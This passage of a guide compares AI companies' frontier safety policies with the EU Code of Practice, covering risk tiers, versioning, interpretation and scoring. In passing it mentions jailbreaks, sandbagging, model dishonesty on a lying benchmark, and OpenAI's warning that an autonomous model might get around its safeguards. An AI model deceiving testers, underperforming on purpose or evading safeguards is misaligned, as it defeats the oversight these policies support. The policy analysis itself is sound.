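Each filled cell should contain the exact quotation, its page, the relation and a short reason. The quotation should be exact because paraphrases lose parts of the requirement. In the sheet on risk analysis, the Future of Life Institute's paraphrase of Measure 4.1 keeps the safety margin but omits the rule that at least one tier must lie above what the model has reached. METR quotes that rule word for word, but its extract stops before the safety margin and the duty to justify the criteria. An analyst who split either version into rows,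 rather than the original, would miss some of the requirements.

Scarfone and colleagues recommend mapping a representative sample first and asking other experts to review it. This reduces individual bias and inconsistency, and can expose a badly chosen purpose or set of relations before the analyst completes the table. NIST's own programme adds a screening by NIST staff and a public review before a mapping enters its catalogue.

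The second reader's check is more informative if they read the quoted texts and choose a relation before seeing the first reader's choice. If the two disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or the requirement may be ambiguous. NIST advises analysts to record and share such ambiguities because doing so can help improve the next version of the document.

### Measure 4.1, part by part

Measure 4.1, on deciding whether a risk is acceptable, can be split into eight sub-requirements:

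1. The company sets tiers for every systemic risk it has identified. For risks other than the four named ones, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.
2. It defines the tiers in terms of model capabilities. It may add other measures, such as the model's propensities (what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do) or estimates of risk.
3. The tiers are measurable.
4. At least one tier is above what the model has reached.
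5. The company describes how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk is acceptable.
6. It describes how it decides whether the overall risk is acceptable.
7. It justifies why this use of the tiers ensures that the risks are acceptable.
8. It applies a safety margin that allows for changes in the sources of risk, errors in assessment and failures of its safeguards.

The table below compares four companies' policies with the Code's three requirements for the tiers themselves. OpenAI's clauses come from version 2 of its policy, dated April 2025. Those from Google DeepMind's version 3.0 and Microsoft's framework are taken from METR's quotations, and xAI's come from the Future of Life Institute's summary of its August 2025 policy.

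| Requirement | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined by capability | Yes | Yes, with expected harm added | Mostly | Doubtful |
| Measurable | Depends on the reading | Depends on the reading | Depends on the reading | Yes, for two risks |
| One tier not reached | No, for GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Yes, while the model stays under the limits |

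OpenAI and Google DeepMind easily meet the Code's capability requirement. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model could do on its own or help someone do. Google DeepMind's first level for CBRN weapons combines the help a model gives attackers with the additional harm expected from it, which the Code allows.

Microsoft's levels also describe capabilities, but in the wording METR quotes, a model is at the Low level for CBRN weapons if it "does not respond" to relevant queries or gives only public information. A model may refuse queries it is able to answer, so a capable model with good refusal training could be rated Low. METR also found a clause in Microsoft's framework on drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing, which should make this less likely.

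xAI's thresholds are harder to fit to the Code. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI's model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. For loss of control, it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie. Both figures describe how a model behaves when asked. A model could know a great deal about pathogens and still stay under the first limit because it refuses to answer. The Code allows a company to use propensities in addition to capabilities, but not instead of them, so on a plain reading xAI's thresholds fail this requirement.

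xAI has the strongest case on measurability, because it gives numbers and names its tests. It developed its biology and chemistry benchmark with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. However, the Future of Life Institute reports that xAI's numerical thresholds cover only biological and chemical risks and loss of control. xAI planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks.

OpenAI commits to measurability by tracking a risk category only if it can find or build tests that closely follow the potential for severe harm. However, the Future of Life Institute found no clear link between OpenAI's thresholds and particular tests or scores. The main exception, and OpenAI's most measurable tier, is the Critical level for self-improvement, a risk not named in the Code. One way for a model to reach this level is to produce a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep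 up that pace for several months.

Microsoft defines its levels in words, but quite specifically. A model is at the High level for CBRN weapons if it gives "meaningful uplift" to an expert working on a novel threat or to someone with a science education working on a known one. Researchers could test this by comparing people with and without the model, but the clause does not specify how large an effect counts as meaningful. Applying Google DeepMind's phrase "expected harm at severe scale" would also require an estimate, and the company's threshold for harmful manipulation is exploratory.

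Measure 4.1 does not specify whether a tier needs a numerical cut-off to be measurable. If a cut-off is required, then in the clauses examined here, only xAI passes for any of the Code's named risks. If a clear description that experts can test is enough, OpenAI and Microsoft have a good case for passing, and Google DeepMind has a reasonable one.

The Code requires a tier that the model has not reached, so an analyst cannot check this requirement from the policy text alone. For Google DeepMind, the analyst has to know which levels a particular Gemini model has reached. Microsoft's four-level scale has a level above any model rated High or lower. xAI's thresholds are limits that its models must stay under, so a model that complies with the policy has not reached them. This satisfies the wording of the requirement, but the thresholds may give little warning of growing capability if refusal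 training improves at the same time.

A policy can stop matching a requirement even if its text doesn't change. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no level above Critical. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the framework meets the requirement for a tier not yet reached, because Critical is still above the model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which left no higher tier. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. The announcement gave the same two alternative conditions for Critical as the framework's April 2025 text. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had promised to "evolve" the framework, so a revision was still to come.

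The Preparedness Framework therefore had no cyberattack tier left that Astra had not reached. This is an inference from OpenAI's public documents, not a finding by the AI Office. It applies only to cybersecurity, because OpenAI did not announce that Astra had reached Critical in the framework's other two categories.

OpenAI may have defined a higher tier in its public Frontier Governance Framework or in the Safety and Security Framework that it gives to the AI Office. An analyst should check the public framework before recording a gap.

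A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from only a high-level goal. OpenAI could also argue that these conditions are two separate tiers, and that the second might count as unreached because its description of Astra closely follows the first. This argument is weak because the framework treats Critical as one level with one set of consequences, whichever condition a model meets.

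The third answer is that a short gap between a model's new rating and the next version of the policy may be acceptable. Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to update its Framework without undue delay after an assessment, and a material change in a model's capabilities can be grounds for an assessment. An acceptable gap would still be a reason to report its dates precisely rather than omit it.

The missing tier also affects the timeline estimates under Measure 1.1. If a model has already reached Critical, the top tier, the framework gives the company no higher tier to forecast. Without a higher tier, later models are also harder to tell apart. In November, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The rating does not show whether one of the two models is considerably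 more dangerous than the other.

The Critical tier still had some use. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and the Critical rating imposed stricter requirements than a High rating would have.

OpenAI's framework addresses the rest of the measure, the use of tiers for each risk, by linking each level to consequences for deployment or development. The Future of Life Institute found no such link in xAI's policy.

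Clauses on overall risk are harder to find in these policies, because each threshold covers a single category of risk. OpenAI comes closest in its entry for the High cyber level, where it warns that a model able to act autonomously for long periods might get around OpenAI's technical safeguards, and that OpenAI could then lose its ability to track all other risks. This covers one interaction between risks but does not explain how OpenAI would judge overall risk.

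OpenAI partly justifies its thresholds by naming the severe harm behind each one. The Future of Life Institute notes, though, that OpenAI does not explain how it set them, and that Google DeepMind refers to "ongoing analysis" without giving details. On the safety margin, OpenAI's sandbagging clause covers one source of error in testing. Deciding how much credit these partial matches deserve is part of grading.

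### Keeping versions apart

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later. Under the same version of the policy, an analyst should have marked the cell as unresolved in mid-August and recorded a gap in September. For this requirement, the table therefore needs the model's name and rating date as well as the policy version.

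The Google DeepMind column of the Future of Life Institute's governance sheet has a more ordinary version problem, because it mixes versions 3.0 and 2.0 of the company's framework. The three cells from version 2.0 cover which councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold, and which council periodically reviews how the company applies the framework.

If someone copied the cells into another table, keeping the column heading but dropping the Future of Life Institute's version labels, the new table would credit version 3.0 with clauses that Google DeepMind may have changed or removed. The analyst should look for each passage in version 3.0. If it is there, they can update the citation. If not, they should leave the version 3.0 cell empty and put the old clause in a separate column. In its risk analysis sheet, the institute labels one Google DeepMind cell with both versions,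 which is clearer.

Row numbers can cause a similar mistake. The institute's row 4.1, on decision making, cites Measures 4.2, 8.1 and 8.2 of the Code, and its row 4.2, on advice and challenge, cites Measure 8.1. An analyst who matched the two documents by number would put clauses about internal councils under the Code's rules for risk tiers. Writing "Measure" before every number from the Code and giving the institute's rows a different prefix helps avoid this.

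When a company publishes a new version of its framework, the analyst has to check the old matches again. In version 2 of its framework, for example, OpenAI split the Model Autonomy category into three. AI self-improvement kept thresholds as a tracked category, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became research categories without them. An earlier match between Model Autonomy and the Code's loss-of-control risk would now refer to a category that no longer exists, and the analyst could not get a tier from two of the three categories that replaced it.

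A company's changelog can help readers find changes between versions of its framework, and Measure 1.3 requires signatories to include one, with a version number, a date and the reasons for each update. But the changelog may be incomplete. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* warns readers not to rely on the changelog in OpenAI's version 2 because it leaves changes out. Comparing the two full texts takes longer but does not depend on the company's account of what it changed.

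The crosswalk also needs its own version number. An analyst may correct a verdict while the policy stays the same, and readers who cite the table need to know which verdict they are citing. Barrett and colleagues include separate fields in NIST's template for the version of the reference document and the version of the mapping.

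## How settled is the meaning of the Code's requirements?

Two analysts comparing the same versions of a policy and the Code can still disagree about whether the policy meets a measure, because many measures depend on words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "state-of-the-art". An analyst has to decide what these words require before judging whether a clause meets them.

The Code's terms are open on purpose. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, explains that the Code mostly sets goals and lets companies choose how to reach them. Campos, who founded SaferAI (whose scores appear above), also thinks this structure makes the Code harder to game, because each measure serves a broader commitment. A company that follows the letter of a measure but leaves the risk unmanaged has still not met the commitment. The disadvantage is that the text alone is often not enough to decide whether a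 company complies.

### Strict and lenient readings

Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example when users try to jailbreak a model (trick it into ignoring its restrictions). A lenient analyst could decide that xAI's limit on answers to restricted biology and chemistry queries, described earlier, meets this requirement for biological and chemical risks. The Code lists refusal training as an example of a mitigation, and xAI specifies how well the refusals must work. A strict analyst would also look for a clause requiring the model to stay under the limit while testers attack it. The strict reading is better because the measure explicitly requires resistance to attack, but it doesn't settle how many successful attacks would be too many.

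Measure 6.1 requires a company to define which attackers its security should stop, "including non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". Campos takes this to mean, in effect, that no non-state attacker, including an insider, should be able to steal the model's weights. He adds that Anthropic narrowed its standard on insider threats ten days before it released Claude Opus 4, which he reads as leaving a gap. A lenient analyst could reply that the measure does not specify which insiders a company must guard against, so a standard that covers ordinary employees but not highly skilled ones might pass.

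Temporary safeguards are harder to judge. According to Campos, Anthropic's policy in August 2025 allowed it to rely on short-term safeguards if a model reached a threshold before the long-term ones were ready. He reads Measure 4.2 as ruling this out. The text seems less strict. It requires "appropriate measures", which can include new mitigations, to make the risks acceptable before the company proceeds. The company can therefore proceed if a temporary safeguard makes the risk acceptable, but not if it only reduces the risk. The analyst should check whether the policy requires the company to show that a temporary safeguard is enough.

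The meaning of "state-of-the-art" also changes over time. Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", so a policy that names particular tests may meet the requirement one year and fall short the next. Campos expects the AI Office to update what the term requires periodically. Meanwhile, an analyst can compare a policy with what other companies do or with the best published research, though the first comparison sets a low bar if the whole industry tests badly.

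Other parts of the Code leave little room for interpretation. Measure 9.3 gives a signatory two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure in which its model was involved, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The Code allows exceptions to these deadlines in "exceptional circumstances", but analysts would rarely disagree about whether a policy includes the deadlines.

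A crosswalk should state how the analyst reads each term in the Code whose meaning is unsettled. If strict and lenient readings lead to different verdicts, the table should show both, so that readers can see that the disagreement is about the Code's meaning rather than the developer's policy.

### What helps to interpret the Code

The best starting point is the Code's own text, including its glossary and appendices. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, ten introductory principles (recitals) precede the commitments. Under one recital, the glossary's definitions apply to the terms it defines. The appendices vary in force. Measure 6.2 requires the security mitigations in Appendix 4, but lets a company replace some of them with others that achieve the same objectives. Appendix 3 contains the detailed rules for model evaluations, but Measure 1.2 exempts the lighter tests that companies run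 throughout a model's life from these rules. The text takes precedence over the Code's diagrams, according to their captions.

The recitals partly clarify "appropriate". One states that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This supports a strict reading for the most capable models. Another recital calls for proportionality, so that the scrutiny of a risk, and especially the detail in documents and reports, depends on the size of the risk. A short report may therefore be enough for a minor risk. Small and medium-sized companies may also comply in simpler ways where this is proportionate.

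Under the recital on interpretation, readers should interpret every commitment and measure in light of the Code's objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. This counts against a lenient reading that would let a company comply without reducing any risk, and also against a strict reading that would only add paperwork. In EU legislation, recitals help explain the binding articles but can't override them, and it makes sense to treat the Code's recitals the same way.

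The same recital requires readers to interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act. The Commission published guidelines on general-purpose models in July 2025, shortly after the Code. A summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, describes them as giving indicative criteria for what counts as a general-purpose model, when it has systemic risk, and when a modification makes it a new model. These criteria help an analyst decide whether a company has duties for a particular model, but they are less useful for deciding whether the company's evaluations are good enough.

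In their statement, the chairs who drafted the chapter asked the AI Office to provide continuing guidance on how to comply in light of new developments. They also recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years. Such guidance shows how the regulator is likely to read the Code, but the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on what the AI Act means.

### The study of Commitment 8

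The most detailed official publication on a single commitment is the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which the EU Publications Office issued on 28 October 2026. Commitment 8 covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk, and the study examines how to interpret it and what providers should prioritise. The study concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification.

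The study uses three common methods of legal interpretation. Literal interpretation looks at the ordinary meaning of the words, systematic interpretation considers the surrounding text and related law, and teleological (or purposive) interpretation considers the provision's purpose. The study also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*. *Effet utile* favours a reading that gives a provision practical effect.

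Measure 8.1 is a good test of these methods because it contains both a general requirement and a specific way to meet it. A company must define and allocate four responsibilities: overseeing the management of systemic risk, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance to the board or a similar body that the process is adequate. The measure "is presumed to be fulfilled" under a particular arrangement in which, for example, the executive who monitors risk management must not also run research or product development.

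Suppose a company's policy assigns someone to give the board assurance but does not mention internal audit, the staff who independently check a company's own controls. The literal method favours the company, because the measure lists internal assurance providers only "if available". So does the systematic method, because internal audit "or equivalent" appears in the arrangement that earns the presumption, which is not the only way to comply. Under the purposive method, however, the board needs assurance from someone able to find fault with the process. Giving this job to the executive whose work needs checking would defeat that purpose, even though it would fit some of the measure's wording.

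This example applies the study's methods but is not one of its findings. It suggests splitting Measure 8.1 into separate rows for what the company must do and what would qualify it for the presumption. A company without an internal audit function or an equivalent would then not qualify for the presumption, but the lack of an audit function wouldn't by itself be a gap.

The study turns its analysis into implementation priorities for all three measures of Commitment 8 and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. An analyst could use the checklist to split Measure 8.1 into rows, but should trace each item back to the Code. The study also compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and recommendations based on that practice may go beyond the Code's requirements.

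The Publications Office's catalogue lists only one author for the study, the Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT). The AI Office is part of DG CNECT, so the study deserves more weight than an outsider's opinion. However, the catalogue describes it as a legal analysis with practical recommendations, not a Commission decision or formal guidelines. It is also debatable whether a study of the Code counts as "AI Office guidance on the AI Act", the phrase in the recital. It is safest to assume that the study does not bind the Commission. An analyst who cites it should label it as a well-placed argument for a particular reading.

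### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office also discusses the Code with the companies that signed it through the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up and the AI Office chairs. The European Commission says the Taskforce's purpose is to "facilitate a coherent application of the Code". At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Taskforce discussed two questions about the safety chapter that affect comparisons with company policies. *Dispatch from Brussels* (Maiziere, 2026), written for the British technology trade association techUK, summarises the AI Office's published account of the meeting.

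Maiziere reports that, in the AI Office's view, monitoring a model after release under Measure 3.5 can include analysing how people use it, and that this analysis can inform several stages of risk assessment. The AI Office sees this evidence as complementing tests before release, not replacing them, so a policy that relies on monitoring users instead of testing the model first would fall short. Leaving out usage analysis doesn't automatically make a policy fail, because the AI Office said only that monitoring can include it, and the Code lists it among the methods a company must take into account.

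The AI Office's view leaves other terms in Measure 3.5 unsettled. The measure also requires companies to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators "adequate free access" to the model. "Free" could mean without charge or without restrictions. "Without charge" fits the surrounding text better, since that text allows companies to select evaluators and apply security measures. But a policy of giving a single evaluator access for a week could still pass or fail depending on how the analyst reads "adequate".

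The other question was about "marginal-risk clauses", which let a company consider its competitors' behaviour when deciding how much risk to accept. As Maiziere describes them, a company might match a competitor that has advanced the frontier by releasing an unsafe model. He reports that the AI Office would allow companies to rely on such a clause only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate safeguards on evidence and procedure. He considers this much narrower than some descriptions of these clauses.

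Even descriptions of the clauses vary. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes them as covering a company that changes its safety approach in response to competitors. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* instead describes them as covering a company that advances its models' capabilities. A company could do either without the other, so an analyst should quote what a policy permits.

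The Code's text gives some support to both sides. Measure 4.2 allows a company to proceed only if "the systemic risks stemming from the model" are acceptable, which suggests judging the model on its own. But a company could argue that its model adds little risk if a rival has already made the same dangerous ability available. The Code sometimes takes other models into account, as in Commitment 6's exemption for models less capable than a freely downloadable one and in the rules for "similarly safe or safer" models. However, neither provision lets a company relax its standards in response to a rival's carelessness, since the exemption covers only security and the reference model in those rules must itself have met the Code's criteria.

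The AI Office's position lies between these readings, since it restricts the clauses without banning them. A clause that let a company weaken its safeguards whenever a rival did so would conflict with that position, and an analyst could give it NIST's label "contrary". A clause would be closer to a match if it applied only in exceptional cases, required evidence about the rival's model and its effect on risk, and named who must approve the decision. The analyst should give each of these conditions its own row.

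This matters for the clauses criticised by the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, which make a pause depend on what competitors do. If a signatory such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has such a clause, it could conflict with a commitment the company made by signing the Code. Meta has not signed, so the AI Office's position is only indirect evidence of how the Commission might judge Meta's policy under the Act.

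It is still unclear how much evidence a company would need. The German trade site Digital Magazin claims that a company must document which rival model it uses for comparison, and that the AI Office may reject the evidence. Neither Maiziere nor CADE reports either claim, and Digital Magazin says the AI Office has not presented a final method. Both claims are too uncertain to use as rows in a crosswalk.

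### Drafts and the final text

The meaning of a requirement also depends on which version of the Code is used. The Commission published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and some comparisons may rest on one of them. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, while the final version has ten, so the same commitment number can refer to different subjects. The chairs warned in the third draft that it did not yet have the clarity and coherence they expected of the final version.

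A requirement may also have changed in strength between a draft and the final Code, so matching the subjects isn't enough. Suppose a table based on a draft has a row for a requirement that companies not retaliate against staff who report risks to the authorities. In the final Code, Measure 8.3 lists this among its examples of a healthy risk culture. A company whose policy omits it might have a gap in that table but still meet Measure 8.3 through other steps. Other laws may still protect the staff.

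To reuse a mapping based on a draft of the Code, an analyst should find the final measure on each subject and compare it word by word with the draft, including any conditions and exemptions. If the wording has changed, they need to reassess the policy clause. They should also read all of the final Code for requirements that were not in the draft, since the older mapping will not cover them.

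## How is a partial match graded?

Many cells in a comparison with the Code will contain partial matches. A company may address only part of a requirement, or address all of it in words that commit the company to very little. The analyst should record what the clause lacks before deciding how much credit it deserves, because two clauses can get the same score for different failings.

### What a partial match can lack

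The examples below come from policies that were current in late 2025, some of which the companies have since replaced.

The simplest shortfall is a narrower scope of risks. As METR quotes it, G42's "initial list" of hazardous capabilities covers only biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. It leaves out loss of control, manipulation, and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's policy addresses loss of control with thresholds for misalignment, but the company calls these thresholds exploratory and adds that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria", according to SaferAI's study, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Measure 4.1 requires acceptance criteria for every systemic risk that a signatory identifies, so an analyst who checks only whether each risk appears would miss this gap.

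A weaker verb can remove an obligation without changing its scope. SaferAI gives "may consider" as typical wording for decisions as important as a pause in development. In its August 2025 policy, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were material and unjustifiable, so it could leave the system running and still comply. Google DeepMind weakened its promise to update safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is acceptably safe, from "will be updated" in version 2.0 to "may be updated if deemed necessary" in version 3.0. Listing safeguards only as examples can also remove the obligation. The Future of Life Institute describes the safeguards in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as illustrative, so OpenAI could adopt different ones without breaking a promise.

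The analyst should compare the company's wording with the Code's, not with the strongest possible wording. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025) also leaves companies some discretion. For example, Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to update its Framework "as appropriate", but without undue delay after an assessment. A policy that promises updates "as appropriate" therefore lacks only the commitment to update without undue delay after an assessment.

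Some companies promise to develop a safeguard later. For models that reach its highest misalignment level, Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches". Measure 1.1 requires a high-level description of the mitigations that a company would need at each risk tier, and a statement that research is under way doesn't describe any. Google DeepMind's security clause is closer to a match. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company linked its levels to published security standards from RAND, a research organisation, but did not list the specific measures because it expected them "to evolve substantially". Measure 1.1 allows planned measures and doesn't require technical detail, so it may be enough for a company to name a recognised standard and work out the details later.

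A policy may also leave it unclear who is responsible. According to SaferAI, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework refers only to the "appropriate governance function", so an analyst should not credit it with the councils named in version 2.0. SaferAI still praises the company for those councils in its summary, although its scores reflect the vaguer wording. In Meta's policy, a leadership team decides whether to release a model, but the Future of Life Institute found it unclear who belongs to that team. Measure 1.1 requires a signatory to describe how it allocates responsibility. A defined role is enough, so Anthropic's policy can refer to its Responsible Scaling Officer without naming the officer.

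Conditions that refer to competitors come in two main forms. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework had an exception for models that had reached a threshold. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival had developed the same dangerous ability without equivalent safeguards. Meta built the comparison into the threshold, which a model reaches only if it "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A rival's release could therefore keep Meta's model below the threshold without Meta using an exception.

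The baseline for measuring a model's effect can work similarly. Amazon measures the help its model gives an attacker "beyond other publicly available research or tools". If those tools include rival models, the same Amazon model could fall below the threshold as rivals improve. OpenAI avoids this for its High biological and chemical level by comparing its model with the tools available in 2021. An analyst who searches only for the word "competitor" would miss this difference.

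Finally, a company may promise the right information to a different audience than the Code requires. In the transparency row of its governance sheet, the Future of Life Institute pairs companies' promises of public disclosure with Commitment 7, which requires reports to the AI Office. OpenAI promises to publish summaries of its capability tests, its reasons for deployment and the safeguards it used, with redactions where necessary. Anthropic promises to publish reports and to notify the US government if a model needs stronger protection than Anthropic's second safety level. These promises cover some of the same content as a Model Report, but they don't commit either company to giving the AI Office the full version.

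The institute's layout is reasonable for showing reviewers how open each company is, but a crosswalk should have separate rows for who receives a report and what it contains. Otherwise, a company that publishes a short summary might get credit for a confidential report it never promised, and a company that reports fully to the AI Office might lose credit because it publishes little.

A single clause can fall short of a Code measure in several ways. According to SaferAI, xAI "may also provide" unredacted versions of its publications to outside testers or "appropriate government agencies". Like Measure 1.4, the clause concerns unredacted text, but it has a weaker verb, no named regulator and no deadline.

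### Three grading scales

METR's presence test records whether a policy addresses a subject, so most of these shortfalls do not affect its result. For example, all twelve policies pass on accountability, but SaferAI's scores for risk governance, which overlaps with much of accountability, range from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. A presence test is quick, fairly easy to repeat, and reliably identifies policies that omit a subject, but it can't distinguish a commitment to do something from a statement that the developer might do it.

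SaferAI grades each criterion on a scale with seven steps:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework does not mention the subject |
| 10% | It barely acknowledges the subject |
| 25% | It partly addresses the subject, with few details |
| 50% | It has a structured approach but important gaps |
| 75% | It gives substantial detail, with minor gaps |
| 90% | It is comprehensive and addresses unusual cases |
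| 100% | It meets the highest possible standard |

The steps are closer together at the ends because SaferAI considers the difference between silence and a bare mention important. Its graders also score discretionary wording lower than a firm commitment, since one purpose of a framework is to let outsiders examine a company's plans before a risk appears.

These percentages are labels for levels of quality and detail, so a score of 50% does not mean that a policy meets half the items on the criterion's checklist. Moving from 25% to 50% may not be as large an improvement as moving from 50% to 75%, although averaging the scores treats the two steps as equal. SaferAI also warns that its criteria assess whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is well designed. A company could get a good score for defining a threshold and still set it too high to identify a dangerous model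 in time.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses letter grades on the US grade-point scale. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, and a plus or minus changes the value by about 0.3. The institute can average the grades from different reviewers. If two reviewers give a company a B and two give it a D, the average is 2 points, or a C, which none of them chose.

A letter grade lets an expert consider things a checklist omits, such as whether a company's clauses work together. But the grade covers a whole domain, so readers can't trace it to a particular measure of the Code.

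### From Amazon's policy to a score

SaferAI's assessment of Amazon shows how a quotation counts toward a company's total score. Criterion 1.1.1 covers whether a framework includes the main risks in the research literature. The risks on its checklist are cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation, and loss of control through automated AI research. A framework earns further credit for dividing loss of control into more specific risks and for citing the research behind the company's choices.

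SaferAI quotes Amazon's statement that its thresholds describe "model capabilities within specified risk domains", then lists the three domains: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. It gives Amazon 25% because several risks are missing. For the next criterion, 1.1.2, on the reasons for leaving risks out, SaferAI finds no relevant passage and gives 0%. The two criteria have equal weight, so the average is 12.5%, which SaferAI reports as 13%.

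This result makes up 40% of Amazon's score for risk identification. The search for unknown risks, where Amazon scored 10%, makes up 20%, and risk modelling, where it scored 11%, makes up the other 40%:

$$0.4 \times 12.5 + 0.2 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 11 = 11.4$$

SaferAI rounds this to 11%. Risk identification is one of four equally weighted dimensions, so it contributes just under 3 percentage points to Amazon's total of 18%.

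SaferAI seems to have made a mistake in its reasons for the first score. It lists nuclear and radiological risks among those Amazon left out, but Amazon's CBRN threshold explicitly includes both. The policy still omits manipulation, and it addresses loss of control at most indirectly, through its coverage of automated research, so the corrected score might still be 25%. If it rose to 50%, Amazon's total would increase by only 1.25 points, because criterion 1.1.1 accounts for 5% of the total ($0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.25$).

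SaferAI's scoring rule also differs from the Code in letting a company with incomplete coverage do well on criterion 1.1.1 if it justifies the exclusions strongly enough. Measure 2.1 of the Code requires signatories to identify the four named risks in every case. A policy with excellent reasons for excluding manipulation could therefore do well with SaferAI and still have a gap against the Code. In a crosswalk, Amazon's policy would get four separate verdicts, with clear matches for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, a doubtful match for loss of control and no match for manipulation.

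### Averages, minimum rules and weights

This table shows how an analyst might score a hypothetical policy against a hypothetical measure with five sub-requirements. The policy gets 1 for each sub-requirement it meets, 0.5 for each it partly meets and 0 for each it misses.

| Sub-requirement | What the policy promises | Score | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review safeguards every six months | Reviews every three months | 1 | 40% | 10% |
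| Cover all four named risks | Covers two of them | 0.5 | 20% | 15% |
| Involve independent experts | The company "may invite" them | 0.5 | 20% | 15% |
| Make an executive responsible | Nothing | 0 | 10% | 30% |
| Send the results to the AI Office | Nothing | 0 | 10% | 30% |

With equal weights, the policy's score is

$$\frac{1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0}{5} = 0.4$$

or 40%. A presence test would pass the policy because it addresses reviews of safeguards. Under a rule that every part must be met, it would fail. The analyst could report a pass, a fail or 40% without changing their reading of a single clause.

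The rule that every part must be met is closest to what a signatory undertakes, since a signatory cannot choose which sub-requirements of a measure to meet. But the rule is harsh as a grading scale, because it would give the same grade to a policy that lacks only a named executive and to one that never mentions reviews. It therefore could not show that a company had improved its policy until the policy met every part.

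The average does not show which sub-requirements a policy meets fully, partly or not at all. The policy in the table scores 40% with one full match and two complete gaps. A policy that scored 0.5 on the first four sub-requirements and 0 on the last would also average 40%, without fully matching any of them.

Even the half points depend on judgement. A company that "may invite" experts could invite nobody, so a strict analyst might score that clause 0, reducing the average to 30%. The average also depends on how the analyst splits the measure into rows. If they divided the six-month review into two rows, one for having a schedule and one for the interval, the policy would meet both and its average would rise to 50%. Adding rows on a subject therefore gives it more weight, even if the analyst assigns no weights.

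Explicit weights can change the result much more. The policy scores 60% under weights A, where the regular review is the core of the measure, but 25% under weights B, where responsibility and reporting count most. The Code does not assign weights to its measures, so the analyst has to defend any choice, including equal weights.

SaferAI's published scores show that this can affect a ranking. The last two columns below give the totals with risk governance weighted at 10% or 40%, instead of 25%, and the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally. These recalculated totals are accurate only to about half a point because they use SaferAI's rounded dimension scores.

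| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | SaferAI's total | Governance at 10% | Governance at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 31.3% | 37.2% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 32.9% | 33.6% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 21.5% | 27.0% |

Giving governance less weight would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, and giving it more would increase Anthropic's lead from about one point to almost four. An analyst concerned with the Code could reasonably choose different weights from SaferAI's.

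Because of weighting, a gap can also have almost no effect on the overall score. None of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. In SaferAI's scheme, a company that added a perfect clause on this would gain less than 0.2 percentage points overall, because the criterion has a small weight within a component that is itself a small part of one dimension.

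Averaging is also the wrong method when a company can reach the same goal in different ways. For some criteria, SaferAI takes the higher of two scores. A company can earn its score for security measures either by describing them and showing that they work, or by having strong outside verification. This rule did not change the scores for security measures or for safeguards against misuse, because no company did better on outside verification than on its own description.

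The Code also offers some choices of this kind. For example, a signatory may replace certain security measures with equivalents. In these cases, the analyst should count the option that the developer's framework matches best.

### The peer ceiling

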